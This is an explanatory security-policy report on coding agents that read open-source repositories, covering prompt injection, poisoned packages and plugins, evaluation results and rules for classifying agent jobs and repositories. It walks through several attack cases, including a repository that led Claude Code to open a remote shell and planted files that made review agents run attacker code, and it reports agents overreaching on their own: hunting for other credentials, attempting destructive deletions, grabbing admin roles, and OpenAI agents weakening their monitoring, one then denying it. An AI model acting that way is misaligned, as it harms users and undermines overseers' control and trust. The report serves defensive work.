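# Security policy for coding agents that read open-source code and hold shell, file and credential access

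## How text in a repository can become commands on a machine

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read files, run commands and call online services in a loop until it has finished a task. Developers use coding agents to fix bugs, write tests, update old code and get unfamiliar projects running. Two of the best known are Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. Others, such as Cursor, are built into a code editor. Most software depends on open-source code, which anyone can reuse, so much of the material agents work on comes from outside the organisation using them. Authors usually publish open-source code in a repository, which is a project's folder of files together with the history of changes to them.

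Coding agents read text that anybody could have written, and they can act on company systems with an employee's powers. Companies usually try to keep these two things apart. A security policy for coding agents sets rules for combining them, and understanding how the text leads to action helps in writing or judging one.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. The program around it, called the harness, carries out actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the cycle between model and harness in OpenAI's Codex.

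The harness first assembles a prompt, the full text that the model will receive. The prompt contains standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may request, a description of the working folder and, at the end, the user's request. The model then responds with either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command that lists the files in a folder. (The shell is the program through which a computer accepts typed commands.) If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model, which proposes its next step. A single user request can set off hundreds of these rounds.

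Each new prompt contains the previous one word for word, so a file the agent opened in the third round is still part of the model's input in the thirtieth, unless the prompt has grown too long and the harness has replaced it with a condensed version. In Bolin's example, the user asks for a diagram in the project's README, the repository's introductory document. The model requests a command that prints the README, and the harness adds the contents to the same list that holds the user's request.

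### Why the model can confuse a file with its user

The README in that example was harmless. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems, tested whether someone who controlled only a public repository could take over the machine of a developer who opened it with Claude Code. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, they built a repository for the test, copied it to a machine and asked the agent to get the project running.

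The agent read the setup notes and installed the packages they listed. When it tried to use the software, it got an error message that the project needed initialising first, which gave the command to run. The agent ran that command, as a human developer might have done. The command started a script, the script fetched another command from a source the attacker controlled, and the attacker gained an interactive session on the developer's machine. The developer saw two lines of ordinary setup output. No file in the repository contained the harmful command, and the agent never saw it. The attack was possible because the agent could run shell commands, with network access, from the developer's own account.

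It is hard to say what the agent should have refused. Setup notes are meant to be followed, and an agent that ignored every instruction in a repository could not do the job. The agent has to separate the instructions that serve the user's request from those that do not, but it receives the request, the notes and the error message as one stream of text.

In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The name dates from 2022 and recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for data, such as the name box on a web form. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns that the comparison misleads people. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely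 because a database lets them fix in advance which part of a query is the command, so nothing in the data part can run. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that designers should treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that outsiders can induce to misuse privileges they lack themselves.

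Model developers try to separate commands from other text by wrapping each piece of text in tags that mark its source, such as the user or a tool, and training the model to obey the user and treat what a tool returns only as information. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models keep these sources apart internally. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity which tag surrounded a passage. They then applied the probe to text whose style didn't match its tag. In three models, when text written like a user's was tagged as tool output, the probe still gave it a 79 to 88 percent probability of being user text. This confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2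 percent where the probe found the least confusion to 70 percent where it found the most.

Newer products resist prompt injection better. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test three recent Claude models running with a permission classifier, a model that decides in place of a person whether an agent's proposed action may run. Willison (2026) reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that none of the 720 injection attempts, across 72 scenarios, succeeded. The result is good evidence about the injections the testers prepared, but weaker evidence about an attacker who fails, revises and tries again. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which persistent human attackers almost always got past models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

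Willison has a different worry. A project's documentation could tell the agent to run a helper package before the tests, which is a normal instruction for documentation to give, and the package could steal data. Willison does not see how any version of the classifier could stop that.

### Text that steers and code that runs

Willison's example illustrates the difference between repository contents that do harm by steering the agent and those that do so by running as code.

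Text that steers an agent can appear almost anywhere. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a security non-profit, lists bug reports, descriptions of proposed changes, review comments, READMEs, error traces and release notes. It also lists instruction files, which are repository files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that an agent loads automatically as guidance. The text has no effect until a model reads it and acts on it.

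An agent can run other people's code just by issuing an ordinary command. Building a project, running its tests and installing its dependencies all execute such code. OWASP's list of files that can be executed this way includes build scripts, package scripts and container definitions. Package installation was long the easiest way for such code to run. Until this year npm, the standard installer for JavaScript packages, automatically ran a package's scripts during installation. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), version 12, released in July, runs them only if the user explicitly allows it. The change helps, but an agent that then runs the project's tests will still execute the installed code.

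In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches victims through software or tools they install, often packages they have good reason to trust. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) describes a recent example. On 17 November 2026, two poisoned releases of Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, appeared on the public index of Python packages. The package has about 190,000 downloads a month. The added code ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used the framework, and the framework kept working normally.

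Attackers can also tamper with the agent's own software. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes a malicious version of the extension that adds Claude Code to a code editor. Anthropic did not make this version, which was available to Cursor users for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026 and affected at most 5,000 of them by Cursor's count. It added the attacker's key to the list of keys that can log in to the machine and opened a connection to the attacker's server.

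The two routes also combine, as in the 0DIN demonstration, where the text led the agent to the code. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, got the same result in a more awkward setting, a security review. They gave agents from Anthropic and OpenAI an untrusted codebase to review, and instructions hidden in it caused the agents to run the attacker's code on the reviewer's machine.

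A model that resists prompt injection perfectly will still run a poisoned package if its task requires installing it, and vetting every package does not protect the agent from malicious instructions in a bug report. Limiting what the agent's commands can access reduces the damage from both attacks.

### Why the agent has the developer's access

An operating system normally gives a program the rights of the account that started it, so when a developer launches an agent from a terminal, the agent's commands run under the developer's account. They can open any file the developer can open and use the logins that the developer's tools have saved. They can also read environment variables, the named values that programs pass to one another, which often hold credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that prove identity to a system). The agent has all this access by default unless someone restricts it.

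OWASP adds that many developers let the agent act without asking them, so it works with their full permissions and very little oversight. It considers a hijacked agent as damaging as a compromised workstation. For example, the code in the Microsoft package searched the environments of up to 300 other running programs, copied saved logins for cloud, code-hosting and packaging services, and requested new tokens from cloud providers. StepSecurity, the firm that analysed the package, could not confirm that any provider issued them.

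David C estimates the worst case as whatever would follow from giving the attacker direct use of the agent's tools. This rule is useful because it doesn't require guessing how the attack will happen. If an agent can publish a software release, so can an attacker whose injection succeeds, however unlikely success is.

### Dangerous actions without an attacker

All of this might suggest that an organisation which only lets agents near its own code can do without a policy. Anthropic's experience with its own staff points the other way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

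- Overeagerness: the agent has the user's goal right but goes further than the user would approve.
- Honest mistake: the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by treating a shared resource as a test copy.
- Prompt injection: planted instructions redirect the agent to the attacker's purpose.
- A misaligned model: the model pursues a goal of its own.

Only prompt injection requires an attacker. Two cases from Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour show how ordinary the other causes can look. In one, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, instead of asking for help, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens that might work. In the other, a user told the agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a shared computing cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, though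 it might have belonged to a colleague. The token search is clearly overeagerness, while the attempted deletion looks more like a mistake. These attempts were possible only because the tokens were readable in the first case and, in the second, the agent's account could at least attempt to delete jobs it had not created.

In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not see the fourth cause, misaligned models, in practice. But in several incidents that summer, Claude models took unauthorised actions on real systems during security tests, with their usual cyber safeguards removed, although no outsider had planted anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, blames failures of operational security and two faults in the models. The first is motivated reasoning. The testers had told the models that the environment was simulated, and the models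 may have interpreted evidence to the contrary in a way that preserved that assumption. The second is recklessness, a willingness to do harm on the real internet to solve a narrow exercise.

Those conditions were unusual, and a company whose developers use a standard product might reasonably discount them, but the OpenAI cases that Help Net Security covered in October are harder to discount. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two agents that, during routine engineering work, weakened the monitoring OpenAI uses to catch AI misbehaviour. Each first stretched an ordinary instruction to cover the change, and one denied making it when its user asked. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet.

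Nobody outside the companies can say how common such behaviour is. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, 25 of them with elements of both overreach and deception. Public documents are the source for 24 of the cases, and METR believes that most of those happened in real use. The catalogue gives no rate and depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose, and METR cannot rule out that much worse incidents went unreported or unnoticed.

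### What the policy has to decide

Anthropic's answer to all four causes is to block the action. An organisation can do this without working out whether an agent was hijacked, careless or something worse, which OpenAI could not determine for its own agents. But the organisation has to decide in advance which actions an agent can take at all.

The AI Now Institute recommends against any agent that takes in untrusted data while it can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems. It also recommends against agents whose output informs security decisions or feeds automated processes that do not sanitise their input. For cyber defence and critical infrastructure, it advises against agents altogether. Few software companies will go that far, because much of what they want a coding agent to do is read and run outside code. But a policy can vary the conditions in that advice, which involve three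 decisions.

The policy must specify what agents read, particularly how much untrusted content, meaning any text or code that someone outside the organisation could have written or changed. It must also specify which files, commands, network addresses and credentials agents can reach, and where their output goes. A proposed code change may go to a developer who reads it or to a CI pipeline, the automated jobs that build, test and release code, often with their own credentials. These decisions depend on one another. An agent can do little damage, even if the repository is hostile, when it works on an isolated machine with no credentials and no network access beyond its link to the model, and reports to a person who checks its findings. If the same machine held a release key, one bad instruction could affect every customer.

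## Sorting agent jobs by what they read, can do and feed

The same coding agent poses different risks when it tidies an internal program and when it examines a library written by strangers. A policy therefore works better when it sets rules for each agent job, meaning one kind of work with fixed inputs, permissions and destinations for its output. Researchers, governments and agent vendors have proposed basic rules for deciding which jobs are acceptable. They disagree, partly because they have different harms in mind and partly because some trust the models much more than others do.

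### The competing rules

The strictest rule is the AI Now Institute's advice, described at the end of the previous section. It keeps an agent away from untrusted data if any one of four conditions holds: the agent can run arbitrary code, can reach security-critical environments (including its own host machine), feeds a pipeline that does not sanitise its input, or informs security decisions. A coding agent on a developer's laptop normally meets the first two from the start. AI Now addresses the advice to organisations with safety-critical operations, but its reasoning, that models cannot reliably tell data from instructions, also applies to a company that makes a calendar app.

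Other rules forbid only certain combinations. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, whoever wrote the untrusted content can have it fetch the data and send it out. Willison counts almost any outgoing request as communication, including loading an image or showing the user a link to click. A single tool can provide all three. GitHub's official connector for agents could read public issues, which anyone could file, open private repositories and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed what it found there. In a June 2026 note, Willison argues that the outgoing connection is by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making the agent much less useful.

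Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond theft. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of these properties within one session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

A session here means the work done in one context window, the text available to the model at one time. If a job needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires supervision, either by a person who approves actions or by another reliable check.

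The important addition is "change state", which Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed because the trifecta covers only stolen data. This year, the maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing tool, added an instruction for coding agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. According to AI Now, Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, while other agents did not. An agent that obeyed would have destroyed work without needing secrets or a network connection, so the trifecta does not cover this attack.

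Meta's rule does not fully cover the case either. It allows an agent to read hostile text and change things, provided the agent cannot reach anything sensitive, so much depends on what an organisation counts as sensitive. A developer's uncommitted work probably should count, because the only copy is on one laptop.

Governments have sorted jobs by consequence instead. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* jointly with the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They recommend starting small and widening access as organisations gain experience. They also say a person should approve any high-impact action beforehand, and the system's designers or operators,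 not the agent, should decide which actions those are.

This approach covers an agent's own mistakes as well as attacks. Its weakness is that the agencies name criteria (impact, likelihood and reversibility) but do not sort common coding jobs by them, so two companies could classify dependency updates differently.

The vendors allow much more. According to *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), the company's own staff may use Codex broadly inside a sandbox, which is a set of limits that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces on what a process can read, write and contact. Administrators fix the permitted sandbox modes, and users cannot override them. Codex can reach a list of expected sites, cannot reach forbidden ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. When it asks to go outside the sandbox, the Auto-review feature passes the request to a second agent, which can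 approve low-risk actions by itself. None of the rules the paper describes depend on who wrote the code that Codex is reading.

Anthropic relies more heavily on its permission classifier. Auto mode, now the default in most of its plans, blocks actions that the classifier labels irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. Anthropic also makes auto mode the default for its own staff, though it advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

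AI Now and the vendors disagree about whether a model, or a second model checking the first, can be trusted to stop an attack, and each side can cite a test that supports its view.

### Two tests with opposite results

AI Now published the security-review attack from the previous section under the name Friendly Fire. Its researchers added a few files to a copy of geopy, an open-source Python library that looks up geographic coordinates. The files included their own program and a README that recommended a security check. Running the check started the program. The researchers then asked the agent, in one short sentence, to perform security testing on the folder.

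The set-up was otherwise an ordinary Linux system or container with no plugins or special configuration. Claude Code ran in auto mode with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8. The tests covered four Claude Code releases, from 2.1.116 to 2.1.199. Codex 0.142.4 ran in Auto-review mode with GPT-5.5.

With each of these models, the agent read the documentation, examined the planted program, judged it safe and ran it without asking the user. The harm was possible because the agent could run shell commands on the classifier's approval alone. In some runs Sonnet 5 recognised that the added files did not belong to the official library, and in others Opus 4.8 noticed a discrepancy in the program, but both models still ran it.

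The researchers built the attack for Sonnet 4.6 and did not need to change it for the others. They say they repeated it "numerous times, with success", but they do not give the number of attempts or failures, so the success rate is unknown. Friendly Fire shows that the attack works on widely used products in their normal settings, on a job that both vendors advertise. The researchers stopped as soon as their code ran, and did not try to steal anything or break out of a container.

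The Trajectory Labs evaluation that Anthropic commissioned reports attack success rates. The testers kept the 72 scenarios from Anthropic and ran each 10 times. They counted an attack as successful if, outside a test, it would have led to an irreversible and harmful action such as leaking sensitive data, committing financial fraud or phishing for credentials. They tested Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5.

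| Model and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | None of 720 |
| Recent Claude models with permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the percentages correspond to 42 and 137 successes in 720 runs, so Auto-review stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. For Claude, the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. If the 0.09% is an average over three models with 720 runs each, that is two successes in 2,160. The zero is therefore good evidence that the Claude models resist these attacks, but weak evidence that auto mode blocks them. In a more direct test of the classifier, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The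 classifier missed 7% of them even after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic cautions that this is not the miss rate on ordinary traffic.

The comparison between vendors also needs care. OpenAI's model had higher attack success rates on browser tasks, and Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, which lacked the protections both companies build into theirs. An agent that only reads repositories might do better than 5.83%. OpenAI had also released a newer version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the figures.

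The two tests used slightly different software and mostly different models. Better models cannot fully explain the apparent conflict between their results, though, because Sonnet 5 was in both.

The kind of task probably matters more. Auto mode checks proposed actions against the user's intent, and an injection that tells an agent to send data to a stranger plainly conflicts with that intent. In Friendly Fire, the user had asked for security testing and the agent ran a program that looked like a security test, so the action fitted the request even though the program was harmful. Willison's objection about a malicious helper package, described earlier, concerns the same problem.

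The tests also had different aims. AI Now looked for an attack that worked and published it. Trajectory Labs counted how often a fixed collection of attacks succeeded. The testers had optimised those attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then used them on the others. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues that Willison summarises, shows how much further a persistent attacker can get. The researchers attacked 12 published defences, revising their attempts as they went, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The original reports for most of those defences gave attack success rates near zero.

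Later models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. For coding, Digital Applied (2026) cites Anthropic's own safety report on Fable 5, in which attacks that adapted to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls the later Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of injections hidden in content.

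According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 rarely failed against direct injections in OpenAI's tests but failed more often when the attack came through tools and outside content, as it does when a coding agent reads a repository.

None of these results rules out a successful attack by a determined attacker. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that less than three weeks after Anthropic published its figure of zero, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that he says works 80% of the time.

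### From a success rate to a risk

A small success rate can add up over many exposures. If each exposure to hostile content has the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *n* exposures is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At the 0.09% that Anthropic gives for its models without permission checks, the chance over 1,000 hostile exposures is 1 − 0.9991^1000, or about 59%. At 5.83%, it passes one half after 12 exposures.

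Hostile exposures are much rarer than files read, because most repositories contain no attack. A small firm whose agents work mainly on its own code might take years to meet 1,000. A firm that points agents at every new bug report on a popular project could get there far sooner, because filing a hostile report takes an attacker almost no effort. The formula also assumes that the attacks are unrelated. A thousand copies of one attack will tend to all fail or all succeed, which is dangerous if the attack is like Rehberger's.

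The true success rate can be above zero even when a test records no successes. The usual upper bound is the highest rate *p* that would still produce no successes in *n* runs 5% of the time, found by solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, or about 0.4% for 720 runs.

That figure is valid only if the ten runs of each scenario are independent, and they may not be, because a model that spots a trick on the first run will often spot it on the next nine. If the repeats add no information, the test contains only 72 independent results, and the bound rises to about 4%. The right figure lies between the two and applies only to attacks drawn from the same kind of collection.

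Even the lower bound allows for a true rate of 0.4%, which would make at least one successful attack in 1,000 hostile exposures about 98% likely. The Trajectory Labs result is also compatible with a risk too small to matter.

Such figures are useful for choosing a product, since none in 720 against 42 in 720 is a real difference, even allowing for who paid for the test. But they are a poor reason to let an agent that reads strangers' text hold a key that can publish software. Willison notes that stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security, because attackers look for the remaining 5%.

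### Five jobs under each rule

Applied to five common jobs in their usual form, the rules give these results. The letters are Meta's three properties.

| Job | AI Now Institute | Willison's trifecta | Meta's Rule of Two | Five Eyes guidance | OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing internal code, with a login that can submit changes | Acceptable only if no outside text or packages reach the agent | Acceptable: no untrusted content | Acceptable: B and C | Acceptable for low-risk code, with narrow access | Allowed within enforced limits |
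| Reviewing an unknown library on a developer's own machine | Barred: runs code, reaches the host and informs a security decision | Unsafe: all three present | Needs supervision: A, B and C | Unsuitable with the developer's broad access | Allowed within enforced limits |
| Updating dependencies, running tests and proposing the change | Barred: runs outside code | Unsafe if private code and an open network are present | Needs supervision: A, B and C | Acceptable for low-risk software if a person approves the change | Allowed within enforced limits |
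| Triaging public issues, with a login that also opens private repositories | Barred: reaches sensitive services | Unsafe: all three present | Needs supervision: A, B and C | Unsuitable until the login is narrower | Allowed within enforced limits |
| Deploying an approved build to production | Acceptable only if the agent reads nothing from outside | Acceptable: no untrusted content | Acceptable: B and C | High-impact: needs a person's prior approval | Anthropic advises personal review; OpenAI can block commands or require approval |

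Internal code is harder to classify than it looks, because few codebases are purely internal. Meta gives an example close to this category, an agent that works across a company's own infrastructure and can change production systems. To keep out untrusted content (property A), Meta filters what the agent reads according to who wrote it, and has people review the filter's mistakes. But once an agent opens an installed package's documentation, or reads an error message the package produced, it is reading outside text. The job then moves from acceptable to supervised without anybody having changed a setting. A policy that uses the category should specify whether installed packages count as internal. They fit the definition of untrusted content, because someone outside the company can change them.

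Dependency updates carry a risk that the vendors' approach leaves open and injection tests do not measure. In March 2026 Willison pointed out that auto mode by default allowed the agent to install any Python packages a project lists. Unless the project pins each one to an exact, reviewed version, the installer may fetch a release that an attacker published an hour earlier. Attackers had compromised the Python package LiteLLM the same morning Willison wrote.

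Issue triage improves the most from a small change, which is limiting the agent's login to the public repository. This largely removes property B and the risk of the theft that Willison described in GitHub's connector. The agent can still post foolish or offensive replies in the company's name, but that is a much smaller problem.

The rules conflict most sharply over deployment. An agent that reads only reviewed, internal material passes the Rule of Two even if it has enough power to take down a company's service. Meta says its rule does not protect against agent mistakes or excessive privileges, and Anthropic's experience suggests how large the mistakes can be. In one long session inside the company, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running containers) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In another case, someone asked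 for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode stopped both actions. No outsider was involved in either case, so a rule about untrusted content would not have applied.

For an ordinary software company, the Rule of Two is the best first sort because it covers theft and sabotage and an engineer can apply it by looking at a job's configuration. Jobs that combine B and C also need the Five Eyes test, which covers how bad an honest mistake could be and whether anyone could undo it. Every job that includes A also needs AI Now's two conditions about output, because Meta's properties describe what an agent can touch but not who will rely on its conclusions.

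### A disposable machine with no credentials

The rules are hardest to reconcile when an organisation has already removed nearly everything worth stealing. Suppose a script creates a virtual machine for each library review and deletes it afterwards. The machine holds the library and the agent, but no credentials or company code, and its only network connection is to the model.

Willison's rule allows this because there is no private data to take. It resembles one of Meta's examples, a web research assistant that may visit any site because its browser runs in a restrictive sandbox with no saved logins. The Five Eyes agencies recommend isolating agents to limit the damage when one fails, and a throwaway machine isolates them well.

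AI Now would still reject this arrangement. The agent can run arbitrary code, and AI Now does not regard a sandbox as a reliable barrier because an attacker who can run code inside one can look for a flaw that lets them out. That risk may be reason enough for a power station not to use the agent. Most companies, though, should compare it with the likely alternative, which is often a developer installing the same library on a laptop full of saved logins. Making the attacker find a second flaw to reach a machine with little on it is much safer than that.

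The details of a job's set-up matter more than its label. If the machine has open network access, an attacker could use it to send spam or attack other people's systems, even though it holds no secrets. Data can also leave through the agent's connection to the model. In January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor showed that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, could send a user's files to an attacker through Anthropic's own servers, which its network rules allowed it to contact. An empty machine has nothing to send, but if someone copies a private repository onto it to see whether the library fits, the job has changed and the organisation should classify it again.

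AI Now's objection about output still applies after all of these precautions. An agent that has followed a planted instruction can report that the library is clean, and deleting the machine does not delete the report. Meta's rule has a related loophole, because it counts properties within a session and a new session starts with an empty context window. If a developer pastes the review into a second agent that has company credentials and can change code, that agent reads text the library's author influenced. It then has all three properties, although each session, checked alone, seemed to have only two.

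The rule for this job should therefore specify both the machine and who or what receives the review. A person can read the review as one opinion about the library, but if another agent reads it, the organisation should treat it as untrusted content, like the library itself.

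## Deciding which repositories an agent may read

A disposable machine with no credentials, company code or network access suits a one-off library review, but an agent can't do most everyday work there. Developers need to know in advance where an agent may open each repository and what it may do there. One workable scheme is to sort repositories into internal, reviewed external and unknown.

### Three classes of repository

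| Class | What belongs in it | Where an agent may open it | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Code that only staff can change | A developer's machine or a company server, inside a sandbox | Read, edit, build and test; propose changes through a login limited to that repository |
| Reviewed external | One exact commit that a named person has reviewed and copied to company storage | A sandbox with no personal or production credentials | Read, build and test, with network access only to the model and the company's own package server |
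| Unknown | Everything else, including newer commits of reviewed projects | A disposable machine with no credentials or company code | Read; run code only if the job needs it, with no network access except to the model |

The class applies to a single commit, which is one recorded state of a repository. If a team reviews a library in March, the version its maintainers publish in April is still unknown.

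To move a commit from unknown to reviewed external, the reviewer should:

1. Record the repository's address, its publisher and the exact commit, and check that the publisher is who the developer thinks it is.
2. Copy that commit to company storage, so that later changes to the original have no effect.
3. Read every file that an agent loads automatically or that runs during installation, building or testing, using the raw text, because the formatted page can hide parts of it.
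4. Trace everything those files download.
5. Build and test the project on a disposable machine and note which addresses it tries to contact.
6. Write down the decision, the agent jobs it covers and the date it expires.

The reviewer should not be the developer who wants the code. In a small company, a second engineer is enough. An agent can help by listing scripts or summarising changes, but it shouldn't make the decision, because the agents in the Friendly Fire tests judged a planted program safe and ran it. Anyone should be able to move a repository back to unknown immediately, because a mistaken downgrade wastes only a few hours' work.

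Several events should trigger a new review:

- The team wants a newer commit.
- The project changes owner or gains an unfamiliar maintainer.
- Someone publishes a security warning about the project or one of its dependencies.
- The agent job changes, for example from explaining the code to running its tests.
- The review reaches its expiry date.

Internal repositories can lose their status too. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes an intrusion at a software provider, reported by the security firm Mandiant in September. An attacker hijacked an AI coding assistant session, and the assistant recommended a poisoned package. After someone installed it, the attacker stole credentials and released a worm that spread across roughly 100 internal repositories. After such an incident, the affected repositories should count as unknown until someone has compared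 them with a clean copy.

### What counts as input

A reviewer who reads only the source code will miss much of what can influence an agent or run on its machine.

| Input | What it can do | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction files, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md | Load automatically as guidance | Ignore in unknown repositories; elsewhere, load only after review |
| Agent and editor settings | Start commands when a session begins or a folder opens | Ignore in unknown repositories; elsewhere, load only after review |
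| Agent plugins and skills, and lists of where to get them | Add instructions and code that run with the user's permissions | Ignore the repository's choices; load only reviewed copies from a company catalogue |
| Documentation, code comments, commit messages and error messages | Steer the agent | Treat as data |
| Tests and the files that prepare them | Run as code | Read as data; run only where the repository's class allows |
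| Build scripts, package scripts and container definitions | Run as code | Read as data; run only where the repository's class allows |
| Dependency lists | Determine what an installer downloads | Treat as data; install only through the company's package server |

Some of these rules are much easier to enforce than others. A set-up script can delete instruction files and settings from the working copy before the agent starts, so the agent never loads them automatically. "Treat as data" is only a request to a model, so the policy should assume the agent will sometimes obey a README, and should limit its permissions so that obeying does little harm.

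Settings need particular care because they can run commands before the agent has read anything. Trent describes malware that added a start-up command to Claude Code's settings, or a task to those of the code editor VS Code, so that it ran when a session began or when someone opened the folder. Uninstalling the infected package could leave the command in place because the settings were stored outside the package.

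A skill is a bundle of instructions and scripts for one kind of task. A plugin is an add-on that can include skills, commands and tools. Red Hat (2026) warns that no part of a Claude Code plugin runs in a sandbox. It also warns that malicious text in an otherwise legitimate skill can direct the model to read sensitive files, and says no automated defence covers this danger. A repository can also affect which plugins a developer sees, because Codex reads lists of available plugins from files inside the repository as well as from OpenAI's official directory (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Plugin Management from the Terminal*).

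Public skill collections contain many careless contributions and a few hostile ones. Trent cites a study by the security company Snyk that found at least one critical problem in 13.4% of the skills examined, a category that includes exposed secrets as well as malware. A later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 600. A company catalogue removes most of this exposure. JFrog's *Get Started with the Plugins Registry* describes a commercial version, which limits Claude Code's plugin menu to the plugins allowed for a developer's project.

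### How common planted text is

Hidden attacks on agents are rare where researchers have counted them. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but an agent receives. Two language models picked out text that seemed aimed at AI. After removing text copied from the projects' own templates, the researchers checked the remaining 5,251 items by hand and confirmed 2,281 cases, about 16 per million items searched.

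Only 43 of the instructions to agents were attacks, about one in 3.3 million items, and people with no connection to the project wrote most of them. Another 1,519 were projects' notes to their own agents. Of the rest, 374 steered what an AI wrote, for example by asking a reviewing agent to reply in Japanese, and 345 restricted agents or asked them to identify themselves. Among new issues and pull requests, the rate of all such instructions rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million between June and September 2026. Projects' notes to their own agents drove the growth, while attacks showed no clear trend.

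READMEs are a better guide to what a developer's agent will find in other people's repositories. Nakibly and Babo checked the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories and found hidden text aimed at AI in 107. Four of these were attacks, but they contained only two different texts, each found in a repository and a renamed copy of it. One text, added by the project's lead developer, told agents to buy a digital token. A good reputation with other users is therefore not enough to move a project out of the unknown class.

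The study also searched 250,000 READMEs from newly created repositories and found no attacks. By the calculation in the previous section, that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 83,000. The study did not count visible instructions, source code, commit messages or instruction files, so the total number of attacks is higher.

A README chosen at random is very unlikely to contain a hidden attack, but a developer can't assume the same of a repository sent by a stranger. Hall and Engelbrecht note that an attacker could put a link to a malicious repository in a job posting, a tutorial or a chat message.

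Automated scanners find some planted text, but they also raise many false alarms. When Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub posts for typical injection phrases, 116 of the 123 candidates they reviewed were false positives, many of them from people discussing or testing prompt injection. Of 1,019 items their language models labelled as attacks, hand review confirmed 32. Reviewers can use a scanner to decide where to look first, but if an organisation blocked every flagged repository, developers would soon work around the scanner.

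Removing hidden comments is more useful. The researchers replayed the 43 attacks against five recent models, using imitation tools that recorded requests without carrying them out. Four models never complied. The smallest, GPT-5.6 Luna, followed 8 of the 43, but none after the researchers removed the hidden comments. Each model gave only one response per attack, so the test provides little evidence about attacks that unfold over several steps. Removing hidden comments is still a simple precaution for unknown repositories. In internal ones, it would also delete notes meant for the project's own agents, so Nakibly and Babo recommend filtering by author and keeping what staff wrote.

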